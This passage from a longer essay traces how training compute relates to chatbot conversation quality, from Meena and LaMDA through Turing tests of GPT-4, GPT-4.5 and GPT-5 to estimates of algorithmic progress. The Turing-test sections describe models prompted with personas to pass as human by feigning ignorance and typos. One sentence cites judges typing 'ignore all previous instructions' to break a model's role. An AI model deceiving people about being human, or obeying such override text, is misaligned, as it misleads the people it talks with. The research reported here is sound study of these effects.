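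Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra computation into larger models. Other laboratories followed this advice and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own recommendation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much training compute as Gopher, an earlier model from their company that was four times larger, and beat it on a wide range of tests. Those tests mostly measured knowledge, reading and reasoning rather than the ability to hold a conversation.

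### From loss to conversation

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a neural network to predict the next line of a conversation from the lines before it. One version, trained on IT helpdesk records, could find solutions to some technical problems. Another, trained on film subtitles, managed simple forms of common-sense reasoning. *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (2018), a survey, treats this model as the turning point because it produced new replies from the input alone, without hand-designed features.

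Vinyals and Le reported that inconsistency was a common failure. One would expect this from a model trained on film dialogue, in which thousands of characters have different names and jobs. Jabberwacky had the same problem. Vinyals and Le also described prediction as the wrong objective for conversation, and were pleased that it worked as well as it did. Their doubt was reasonable, since people talk to find something out, be polite or pass the time, while the program was trained only to predict their words.

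Five years later, Adiwardana and colleagues used Meena to make the first good measurements of whether better prediction makes for better conversation. They trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, split into 867 million examples, each consisting of a message and up to seven messages that led to it. The best version had 2.6 billion parameters and trained for 30 days on 2,048 processor cores. It went through the data 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in total, so 6ND gives a training compute of about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. The mid-2010s server that could do 400 billion additions a second would need about 12,000 years for that many operations, and Weizenbaum's IBM 7094 would need 20 billion years.

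To measure conversation quality, the researchers paid raters to judge whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific. Raters marked a reply as not making sense if anything about it seemed confusing, illogical, out of place or factually wrong. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks. A reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific. The final score is the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones.

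The second question stops a program from scoring well with vague replies. The researchers built a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70 per cent of its replies sensible, a higher share than for one real neural chatbot, but none of them specific, so the average of its two scores was 35 per cent. Wallace's all-purpose "No, who won?" would have lost marks for much the same reason.

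Raters chatted with each program for between 14 and 28 turns about anything they liked, and they knew it was a program. For comparison, volunteers also held conversations with each other. The average scores were:

| Partner | Average of sensible and specific |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| Meena, full version | 79% |
| Meena, best basic version | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 48% |

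Mitsuku made sense in 72 per cent of its replies and Cleverbot in 68 per cent, but Mitsuku was specific less often (40 per cent against 45). People made sense 97 per cent of the time and were specific 75 per cent of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to Mitsuku, because its website did not run the version that had won the Loebner Prize, but that can hardly account for a gap of 16 points or more. The format also helped the older programs, because a fair number of the turns in a short chat are greetings and goodbyes, which both handled well.

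DialoGPT, a Microsoft neural chatbot with 762 million parameters, finished behind two programs that relied on hand-written patterns and recycled lines. The result may underrate DialoGPT, because Microsoft had not released its software for choosing replies and the researchers had to write part of it themselves. Even so, training a neural network on a lot of conversation did not guarantee that it would beat the older methods.

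The researchers then compared many versions of Meena that differed in size, design and length of training. Versions with lower perplexity got higher ratings, and the relation was nearly linear. Perplexity accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in scores from live conversations, and for the same share when the versions replied to a fixed set of 1,477 short conversations. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2. More computation lowers the loss, and in this comparison a lower loss went with more sensible and specific replies.

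### Why Meena is thin evidence for a general rule

All of these versions learned from the same data and chose their replies in the same way. They differed mainly in how well they had learned, so it is unsurprising that the better learners talked better. This correlation does not show that two models from different families with the same perplexity would converse equally well. Their perplexities are comparable only if both models use the same test text and the same tokens, because shorter tokens are easier to guess.

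Meena's score did not depend on perplexity alone. The full version used the same trained model as the basic one but scored seven points higher. Two of those points came from better settings for sampling replies, and the other five came from a hand-written rule that discarded any reply too similar to an earlier one. Without that rule, about a third of conversations became repetitive towards the end. In one of them, Meena said it would love to go to Japan and kept repeating this after the user accused it of lying. Hutchens had added much the same rule to HeX in 1996.

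Adiwardana and colleagues said it was unclear whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities. They also noted that their conversations may have been too short to cover deep topics or test long-term memory, and that the ratings did not measure humour, empathy or reasoning. A suspicious judge in a Turing test would probe these areas, among others.

### GPT-3, LaMDA and ChatGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3, also from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was a general predictor of text rather than a chatbot. Training it on 300 billion tokens took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, twice Meena's total. It could hold a conversation if the text it received looked like one.

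LaMDA combined the two approaches. Thoppilan and colleagues trained it on 1.56 trillion words, about half of them from public discussions and the rest from web pages, Wikipedia and programming sites. The largest version had 137 billion parameters. They calculated its training compute as 3.55 × 10^23 operations from the number of chips and the time they ran. (Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion training tokens for LaMDA, which would give less than half as much, so the figure is uncertain.)

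The researchers trained the model in three sizes, so they could check which qualities improved with size. They rated whether replies were sensible and specific, as for Meena, and added four measures. A reply was interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, and safe if it broke none of a list of rules against harmful or biased content. Among replies that made claims about the world, groundedness was the share whose claims a reliable source supported. Informativeness was the share of all replies that contained such supported claims.

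| Version | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only, 2 billion | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 29.2 |
| Prediction only, 8 billion | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 47.1 | 29.5 |
| Prediction only, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Further training, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 | 41.8 |
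| Further training, 8 billion | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 64.6 | 50.2 |
| Further training, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

Judging by the number of chips and days used for training, the largest model took several hundred times as much computation as the smallest. When both were trained only on prediction, the largest was considerably better on facts. Its shares of grounded and informative replies were each 12 or 13 points higher, perhaps because a larger model can store more uncommon knowledge. The share of sensible replies rose by less than four points, and the trivial program that answered "I don't know" had already scored 70 on the same set of conversations. The share of specific replies rose by about three points, which could be chance. If sensibleness kept improving at the same rate for each doubling in size, a model would need to be about a million times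 larger to reach the 92.3 per cent that LaMDA achieved with further training. Three sizes are too few for a reliable extrapolation, but Thoppilan and colleagues also thought that matching this score might take a model several orders of magnitude larger.

Among models trained only to predict text, larger ones were not much safer than smaller ones. People write abusive and dangerous things, so a model that predicts human text better will not necessarily produce fewer of them.

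Even with the gains on facts, a fluent model could still make things up. In one conversation, LaMDA drafted a reply claiming that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró. Her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s, when most of Miró's career was over. People often write this kind of sentence about artists, so training to predict text did little to discourage it. Further training taught LaMDA to check such claims with a search tool, and it replaced this one with a fact about Gascoigne's flower arranging. The search tool also accounts for some of the higher scores on facts in the lower half of the table.

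For the other measures, the researchers had people rate whether replies were sensible, specific and interesting in 6,400 conversations, and whether they were safe in another 8,000. They then trained the model to predict those ratings. LaMDA could now generate several replies, discard any that it rated unsafe and pick the best of the rest, a step at which Ultra Hal had often failed. After this training, the smallest LaMDA scored higher than the largest prediction-only model on every measure except grounded replies. Increasing the model's size also helped more, adding 10 points to the score for sensible replies instead of four. The gains from size and training therefore depended on each other, which makes it harder to credit either with a fixed share of the improvement.

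LaMDA's results also test the rule suggested by Meena, since both sets of researchers evaluated their models on the same 1,477 short conversations. The largest prediction-only LaMDA averaged 65 per cent for sensible and specific replies, while the best basic Meena averaged 72, even though LaMDA was about fifty times larger and used roughly twice the training compute. Different raters may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that Meena learned only from conversation, whereas half of LaMDA's training text was not conversation.

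OpenAI released ChatGPT, a successor to GPT-3 that it had trained further on example conversations and on people's rankings of its replies, in November 2022. OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's training compute. The known figures for Meena, GPT-3 and LaMDA differ by a factor of about two and a half at most, which is much smaller than the gap between them and anything chatbot authors used in the 2000s. So computation probably explains much more of the difference between these models and Cleverbot than of the differences among them.

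### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

A direct test of how training compute affects conversation quality would take models trained with very different amounts of compute, give them all the same further training, and have people rate open conversations with each. Nobody appears to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026, so the comparison of LaMDA's three sizes is still the closest. Recent work has measured parts of this relationship.

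*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments with 17 language models whose training compute ranged over four orders of magnitude. The researchers gave some of the models identical further training for chat, so differences in that training could not affect comparisons among them. Of these models, the ones with more training compute changed people's political views more, and the effect was too consistent to be chance. This is good evidence that more computation makes models more persuasive in conversation, though not necessarily more pleasant or humanlike.

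*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024) reported earlier experiments with single messages, in which the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Size no longer made a significant difference once the researchers adjusted for how well each model had completed the writing task. Small models may have been good enough to write one competent message. A better model may have more of an advantage in conversation, where it has to respond to the other person's objections, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to confirm that this explains the different results.

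*HAL* (2026) describes training models of several sizes to show traits that had made conversation partners seem human in Turing tests. Nearly all improved, but there was no clear relation between a model's size and how much it gained. Two models that started out ahead and gained the most had 14 billion and 1 billion parameters. These gains came from a particular kind of further training, so they do not show that the original training compute was unimportant. A small model can also take a lot of computation to train if it trains on enough text, as the 6ND rule implies.

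Developers still rely on human raters, whom Meena's researchers had hoped to replace with perplexity. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model's team regularly collects new ratings of its conversation on nine attributes, including clarity, tone and understanding of what the user wants. A single underlying factor explained most of the variation in these ratings and correlated at 0.95 with people's overall preferences among replies. The team used people's preferences to calibrate an automatic judge, which then compared Beam with six other models on 455 open-ended prompts. Such a judge gives developers the quick score for conversation that chatbot authors lacked, but the quality of the human ratings behind it limits how accurate it can be.

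## How well do present systems hold a conversation?

Ratings like those Beam's developers collect show which replies people prefer, but not how close a program comes to talking like a person. The best evidence on that comes from Turing tests that the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run since 2023, starting at UC San Diego. Every test included a modern version of ELIZA based on Weizenbaum's DOCTOR script. ELIZA stayed the same while the language models, judges and rules changed, so its score roughly indicates how easy each test was to pass.

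### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

Jones and Bergen ran the first test on a public website and reported it in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Each game was a two-party conversation with a five-minute limit. They tested 45 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which differed mainly in their prompts, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. Across 4,730 games, judges took the best version of GPT-4 for a person 49.7 per cent of the time and the worst 6 per cent. They took ELIZA for a person 22 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the best version of GPT-3.5, at 20 per cent, and correctly identified real people only 66 per cent of the time.

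In 2024 Jones and colleagues repeated the two-party test with 500 paid participants, who each played once. GPT-4 scored 54 per cent, GPT-3.5 scored 50 and real people scored 67. ELIZA got 22 per cent again, so the new judges were probably not much easier to fool. In 2023 GPT-3.5 had fooled judges in only about four of 28 games with the prompt that worked best for GPT-4. The researchers based the 2024 prompt on that one, so GPT-3.5's rise is puzzling. They used a newer release of GPT-3.5 in 2024, which may explain much of the change.

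Jones and colleagues counted GPT-4's 54 per cent as a pass because it was statistically indistinguishable from the 50 per cent they would expect if judges were guessing. This standard is generous, since judges accepted real people significantly more often than they accepted GPT-4 and so could still tell the two apart to some extent.

The harder, three-party test came next. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, who took turns as judge and human contestant. The judge chatted with both contestants on a split screen for up to five minutes. These 1,023 games first appeared in a 2025 preprint, and the journal PNAS published them in May 2026 with a new set of 396 fifteen-minute games.

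| Test | Best language model | ELIZA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party, 2023 | GPT-4, 49.7% | 22% | 66% |
| Two-party, 2024 | GPT-4, 54% | 22% | 67% |
| Three-party, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, 73% | 23% | 27% against GPT-4.5 |
| Three-party, 15 minutes | GPT-5, 59% | 17% | 41% against GPT-5 |

The scores in the first two rows are not on the same scale as those in the last two, but a standard model from research on perception allows a rough conversion. It assumes that each partner gives the judge an impression of humanness that varies in strength from game to game. A judge with one partner answers "human" if the impression is strong enough, and a judge with two partners picks the one who made the stronger impression. Under this model, the 2024 results imply that ELIZA would win about 20 per cent of its games against a person, close to the 23 per cent it won in the five-minute games, and that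 GPT-4 would have won about 40 per cent. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent was therefore a bigger advance on GPT-4 than the raw scores suggest.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as they picked the actual human. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was picked 56 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected of a perfect imitation.

### The persona prompt

GPT-4.5 and Llama did this well only when the researchers told them what kind of person to be. The persona prompt described an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a plainer prompt without the persona, the researchers still told the models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. They also included recent news, a description of the game, and facts that the human contestants would know, such as the pay or the current psychology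 courses. With this prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games and Llama 38 per cent.

| Contestant | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama, no persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
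| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |

Without a persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, did significantly better than ELIZA in either group. However, GPT-4o's score is a poor measure of its ability. Jones and Bergen mention an earlier two-party study in which GPT-4o had a persona and judges took it for a person 77 per cent of the time.

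The most successful prompt in the 2023 test told GPT-4 to be young and a little cheeky, type mostly in lower case, answer in a word or two where it could, be bad at maths and make some spelling mistakes. When the researchers changed the prompt to ask for fewer spelling mistakes, the score fell from 50 to 35 per cent, though the second figure comes from only 57 games. The qualities that usually make a good assistant are a handicap in this test, because judges expect a machine to be correct, thorough and polite.

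For the three-party test, the researchers compared five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study, chose the best combinations, published their hypotheses and then collected new games. The 73 per cent is therefore a fair estimate of how GPT-4.5 does with that prompt, but not with a typical one, and the chatbot on a company's website cannot be expected to pass for a person. The score from the 2023 test may be too high, because the researchers picked the best of many versions from the same games that supplied the score.

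Jones and Bergen point out that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions, and that a developer could train the persona into a model so that it needed no prompt. Both points are true, but in this case people had worked out what would look human and told the model. Bergen drew the same distinction in UC San Diego's announcement, saying that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

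The human contestants had no such coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Nobody has tried this, though it would be easy. If coached people won half their games against GPT-4.5, most of its advantage over real people would have come from the choice of character.

### What judges asked

Judges made small talk about the contestants' day, job or other personal details in 61 per cent of the five-minute three-party games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, like the sum and the chess problem that Turing imagined an interrogator setting.

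Judges were right most often when they did something odd, such as hitting random keys, or tried a command like "ignore all previous instructions", which sometimes makes a language model drop the role it is playing. Few judges tried either. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so perhaps better judges were more inclined to use them.

Questions about human experiences were among the least effective in the three-party test, but in the 2024 test, judges who asked about them were right 75 per cent of the time. The two tests differ in too many ways to prove a trend, but such questions may well have stopped working. A model's training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, and a better model can produce a convincing one of its own.

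Judges mostly explained their verdicts by citing style (a typo, a "humanly" turn of phrase) or how the conversation had flowed. They were most often correct when they cited how a contestant handled questions, for example by always asking one back, or what a contestant did not know. Several judges identified the person because he or she did not know something that any AI would know. Models with the persona prompt had to feign this ignorance.

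ELIZA won some of its games for a similar reason. Judges who picked it as the human wrote that it was sarcastic, or that they did not think an AI would be so rude. By 2025, some people read its habit of turning questions back on the user as human bad manners. Because people now compare ELIZA with ChatGPT, its score is not a perfectly fixed standard.

### Longer games and better judges

Turing's figure of five minutes allows only a short conversation. The median game in the main three-party test lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages. Jones and Bergen ran the fifteen-minute games, which had a median of 22 messages, to see whether more time would help judges identify the machines. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama won 56 per cent, and judges could not reliably identify either of them. They could identify ELIZA, which won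 only 17 per cent.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the original result was not due to time pressure. They are right as far as passing goes, but the longer games may have helped the judges a little. Among online workers, Llama's win rate was nine percentage points lower in the fifteen-minute games than in the five-minute ones, and ELIZA's was eleven points lower. Either drop alone could be luck, but both together are less likely to be. However, the judges in the longer games were different people and may have had more experience of chatbots by then.

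GPT-5 also scored well below GPT-4.5's 76 per cent with online workers. A newer model may be no better at passing for a person, or GPT-5 may have lost some games because they ran ten minutes longer. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because GPT-4.5 never played the longer games. No test in the series has yet used a model more recent than GPT-5.

Jones and Bergen themselves say that tests of an hour or more might be more exacting, and the Kurzweil–Kapor wager requires one.

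The judges were also amateurs with nothing to gain from being right. It is unclear whether experts would do better. In the 2023 test, people who said they knew more about language models were somewhat more accurate, and people improved as they played more games. In 2024 and in the three-party tests, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference. But knowing how a language model works is different from having practised telling one from a person. The improvement with practice in 2023 suggests that somebody who trained with feedback after each game might become quite good at it.

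The students did better than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student 69 per cent of the time.

The most striking result on the other side comes from *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, who later extended the study to newer models. They compared 26 AI models with people on three language tasks and three image tasks. For the conversation task, they collected 82 written conversations of 30 messages each, some between people, some between machines and some mixed. Other people read the conversations and labelled each participant as a person or a machine. They identified people correctly 66 per cent of the time, but machines only 47 per cent of the time.

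The researchers then let judges ask their own questions. A judge put each question to a person and to GPT-3.5 at the same time and compared the answers, for up to twenty exchanges. The judges identified the machine every time. One reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that these judges were trying to catch a machine and could choose their questions, while the earlier judges had only read conversations on set topics such as films and sport. Another is that GPT-3.5 struggled to express human values and emotions, even though it had a personal profile to draw on.

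In the 2024 study by Jones and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had passed for human in half its games, but it had a different prompt and judges had nobody to compare it with. The same family of models can therefore score anywhere from nothing to 50 per cent depending on the set-up, so the claim that a model "passed the Turing test" means little without a description of the set-up.

Zhang and colleagues also found that newer models were not always more humanlike. BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta built for open conversation, imitated people slightly better than GPT-3.5 did. Readers labelled BlenderBot human 67 per cent of the time in conversations between machines, but only 49 per cent when it talked to a person. Across all six tasks, a model's score on standard performance measures was only weakly related to how well it passed for human.

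### Can anything tell the difference?

Judges may fail to pick out the machine because people and machines now write in the same way, or because the judges miss the differences that remain. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inverse Turing Bench*, using transcripts from the five-minute three-party games. They gave various programs 557 pairs of conversations to see whether the programs could identify the one in each pair that involved two people. The original human judges had been right in 55 per cent of these pairs.

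GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, was right in 89 per cent of cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76 per cent. So the machines' messages still differed from people's in ways a program could detect.

The persona prompt made both language models and people less accurate judges. Opus 4.6 picked correctly in 96 per cent of pairs when the contestant had no persona and 59 per cent when it had one. Human judges' accuracy fell from 69 to 40 per cent. GPTZero, which looks for statistical patterns in word choice, was about as accurate whether or not the contestant had a persona. It was right only 59 per cent of the time about ELIZA, which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified every time. GPTZero seems to recognise patterns specific to language models, which ELIZA does not share.

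These figures probably overstate the programs' ability somewhat. The best ones came out later than the models they were judging, and Hager and colleagues note that their training data may have included text by those models. The programs were also told that exactly one of the two conversations involved a machine.

Without that knowledge, older models did very badly. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which seven language models from around the first half of 2025 each questioned one hidden partner at a time. The models called nearly everybody human. They were right about people in 123 of 140 conversations, but they recognised a machine with minimal instructions in only 3 of 49, and never recognised one with a detailed persona. The machines with personas also gave answers about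 as long as people's, averaging 39 words compared with 38.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured how the differences between human and machine text changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They had people and models answer questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. More than 3,800 other people saw pairs of answers and had to pick out the human one or the machine one.

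People could tell GPT-4's answers from human ones fairly well. Their sensitivity, on a scale where zero means guessing, was 1.36 when they looked for the machine and 1.10 when they looked for the human. For GPT-5, these scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27. A simple statistical program that used features such as length, typos and punctuation could still tell GPT-5's answers from human ones in 92.5 per cent of cases, down from 98 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-4's answers had been recognisable mainly because they were too long. GPT-5's were closer to human length but had denser punctuation and fewer typos.

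The newer model wrote more like a person, but the program measured only a small change where the judges saw a large one. Most judges had apparently relied on length, and when that clue weakened they did not make full use of the others. They were judging single written answers, though, whereas a judge in a live conversation can ask follow-up questions.

These results leave open whether the systems understand what they say. Jones and Bergen now describe the Turing test as a measure of humanlikeness rather than of intelligence, which fits what their judges asked about. They also argue that simple tricks cannot fully explain GPT-4.5's success, since it had to seem more human than the real person it was compared with. But their own account of the judging weakens that argument. They say judges compare each contestant with their own ideas of a person and of an AI, so a machine can win by departing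 further from the stereotype of an AI than the real person does. Lower-case typing and a bad attitude might explain much of GPT-4.5's success.

Even with slang, ELIZA could not have sustained a fifteen-minute conversation. The language model had to follow what the judge was saying, answer the question and stay consistent for 22 messages. For forty years, chatbots could not do these things. These abilities matter in judging how well machines converse, whatever one thinks about whether they understand.

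Some researchers would rather drop the comparison with people altogether. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research centre at Cambridge, summarises an article in *Science* that argues that the old focus on humanlike intelligence still distorts discussions of AI, and objects to asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a human. That is sensible advice for most uses of AI, but it is harder to apply to open conversation, because people are the only existing example of how to do it well.

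### Groups and acquaintances

Ordinary conversation often involves several people, who do not wait their turn. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into online chat rooms in random groups of four. After three minutes, every participant, human or machine, had to name the humans in the room without knowing beforehand how many there were.

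The participants still sometimes took models for people, and also made several mistakes the researchers had not expected. The experiment was small and the chats were very short, so it is better evidence that such a test is practical than of how well models cope in a group. A participant in a room of four can also stay quiet, and so has less to do than a contestant who must answer every question.

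In the other tests, judges talked to strangers. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked in *Who are you?* whether a machine could pass for a particular person to people who know that person. They built a system on a language model that could search ten years of one researcher's private messages. Twenty of the researcher's friends and colleagues served as judges and chatted with two hidden participants who both claimed to be the researcher.

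In ten rounds, judges compared the machine with a friend impersonating the researcher, and they chose the machine in seven. In twenty rounds, they compared the machine with the actual researcher, and they chose the researcher in thirteen. Neither result differs significantly from chance. With so few rounds, the researcher's true success rate against the machine could be anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent, so the machine may have been almost as convincing as the real person or much less so.

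The rules also made the test easier for the machine. Participants had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and judges could not ask what they had given the researcher for a birthday. Shieber saw a similar problem in 1991. A friend would naturally start by bringing up something that only the two of them knew, and the message archive would not always contain it.

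Wellyanto and colleagues also describe weaker results from other groups, which show that models are much better at sounding like a plausible person than at imitating a specific one. In one similar test, based on ten years of another volunteer's messages, current methods failed to convince acquaintances but did much better with strangers. In another project, researchers gave models survey answers from many people, more than 500 from each, and asked the models to predict how those people would respond in new studies. The predictions correlated with the real responses at only 0.20.

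### Requests in pieces, memory and speech

Passing for a person in small talk is a different skill from being useful over a long conversation. In a Turing test, a program may even benefit from dodging a question or changing the subject. But someone who wants help with a spreadsheet needs the program to combine everything they have said so far and ask for any missing information.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen models on tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. They gave the models each request in a single message, then split the same request into pieces that a simulated user supplied one at a time. Performance was on average 39 per cent lower when the request came in pieces. The drop came more from unreliability than from lost ability, with models doing well in one run and badly in the next.

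Much of the trouble arose because the models did not ask for clarification. When details were missing, they tended to guess them, give a full answer too early and then stick to it after the user had supplied the facts. A person would more likely ask. Performance fell about as much in larger and stronger models as in smaller ones, and models that reason at length before answering did no better. This is one of the clearer cases in which higher scores on single questions did not lead to better conversation. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the 39 per cent figure may overstate the problem in later ones.

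The Turing tests required systems to remember very little. Contestants in the three-party tests could type at most 300 characters per message, so a conversation of 22 messages ran to no more than 6,600 characters, about three pages. Current models routinely handle that much text. A companion or assistant may have to remember months of conversation. That is often more than the program can send the model at once, so the program must pick out the remarks that matter.

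Zhang and colleagues found that machines became slightly less convincing as conversations got longer, even by 30 messages. The decline was clearest for a small version of GPT-3 talking to another machine. The researchers thought that larger models and some form of external memory would help. GPT-5 and Llama showed no such decline in the fifteen-minute games, which is encouraging, but those conversations were hardly longer.

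Turn-taking was easier still, because the software controlled when the model replied. In the tests by Jones and Bergen, each side could send only one message at a time, and the researchers set how long the machine would appear to be typing. In 2023 the delay was one second plus 0.3 seconds per character and a small random amount, or nearly 14 seconds for a 40-character reply.

In speech, a program would have to judge when to take its turn. People pause in the middle of sentences, interrupt, and murmur agreement without wanting to take over. A listener has to work out from the words and the tone of voice whether a pause is the end of a turn, usually in well under a second. A program that waits for two seconds of silence will seem slow, but one that waits for half a second will keep cutting people off. None of these Turing tests used sound, so GPT-4.5's 73 per cent doesn't show how well it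 would do on the telephone. The tests also don't show whether GPT-5 would handle pauses any better than GPT-4.

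## How much of the improvement came from computing power?

Between Cleverbot and GPT-4.5, developers began using vastly more training compute, but they also had more text, a better type of neural network, paid raters and far more money. These changes reinforced one another. A larger network can learn more from a larger collection of text, and a company that expects a larger network to do better will buy more chips. Because these factors changed together, a graph of conversation quality against any one of them would slope upwards even if that factor wasn't responsible for the improvement.

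### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Training compute can grow because chips get cheaper or because people spend more on them. Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated the fall in chip prices, so growth in spending doesn't support their method.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year, or slightly more than two doublings. If hardware had kept improving at 55 per cent a year, the average Nordhaus found for 1940 to 2001, hardware would account for about 0.6 of a doubling a year. The rest would have come from larger budgets, longer training runs and better use of the chips. Over ten years at these rates, cheaper hardware would have contributed a factor of 80 and everything else a factor of about 17,000.

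The 55 per cent figure is only a stand-in. Ordinary computing improved more slowly after the mid-2010s, while chips designed for neural networks probably improved faster. But even if hardware had doubled in power for its price every year, the rate Moravec saw in the late 1990s, hardware would account for just under half of the doublings.

Low prices did make the spending possible. If computing power per dollar grew by 55 per cent a year, a training run that cost $5 million in 2020 would have cost about $77 billion in 1998, and no company would have paid that much to test whether a chatbot improved.

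### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress means finding a method that reaches the same performance with less computation. Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, led an early attempt to measure it for language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total from that work at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, while training compute itself grew about ten-million-fold. Splitting that growth with the same 55 per cent assumption gives a rough account of those eleven years:

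| Source of improvement, 2012–2023 | Factor | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | about 120 | 2.1 |
| Larger budgets, longer runs, better use of chips | about 80,000 | 4.9 |
| Better algorithms | about 22,000 | 4.3 |

Counted in powers of ten, algorithms contributed about 60 per cent as much as computation, which is within the range Grace found for chess and other fields. Cheaper hardware contributed less than a fifth of the total. However, the table treats the three factors as independent, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the contribution of algorithms depends on the other factors.

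Researchers replaced the components of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time, to see how much more computation it needed. Most replacements changed the amount by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared transformers with LSTMs, an earlier type of neural network that reads text one token at a time and must keep everything it needs from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. All the improvements they tested together, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

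Most of the difference between the factors of 7.9 and 22,000 seems to come from the size of the training runs. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers extended the curves and estimated a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 models. By 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. Of this, 88 per cent (in logarithms) came from the switch to transformers and from the better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. Both changes bring larger gains in larger training runs.

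The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which older method is used for comparison. If nobody had invented anything after the transformer, companies would still have trained larger models every year, and the transformer's advantage over an LSTM would have kept growing. A researcher who used LSTMs as the baseline would have recorded steady algorithmic progress, while one who used the 2017 transformer would have recorded none.

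It also means that the transformer would have been much less useful to people writing chatbots in the 1990s. The fitted curves start at training runs of 10^16 operations. Moravec put an AI researcher's machine in 1998 at 500 MIPS. At that speed, a run of 10^16 operations would have taken about eight months and produced a tiny model with a modest advantage over an LSTM.

One weakness of these results is that the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the estimates for 2023 extend the curves by many orders of magnitude. The researchers also left out improvements in the choice of training text, perhaps worth up to a factor of three, because they considered the existing estimates too uncertain. But they also cite an argument that the figure of 22,000 is about ten times too high, because better methods and larger training runs tended to appear together and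 the original analysis credited some of the effect of size to the methods.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different measure. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 100 per cent, with 50 per cent when C equals D. Two models can then be compared even if nobody has given them the same test. The resulting estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A benchmark score can also rise through later training that does not lower the loss, so the two kinds of estimate need not agree.

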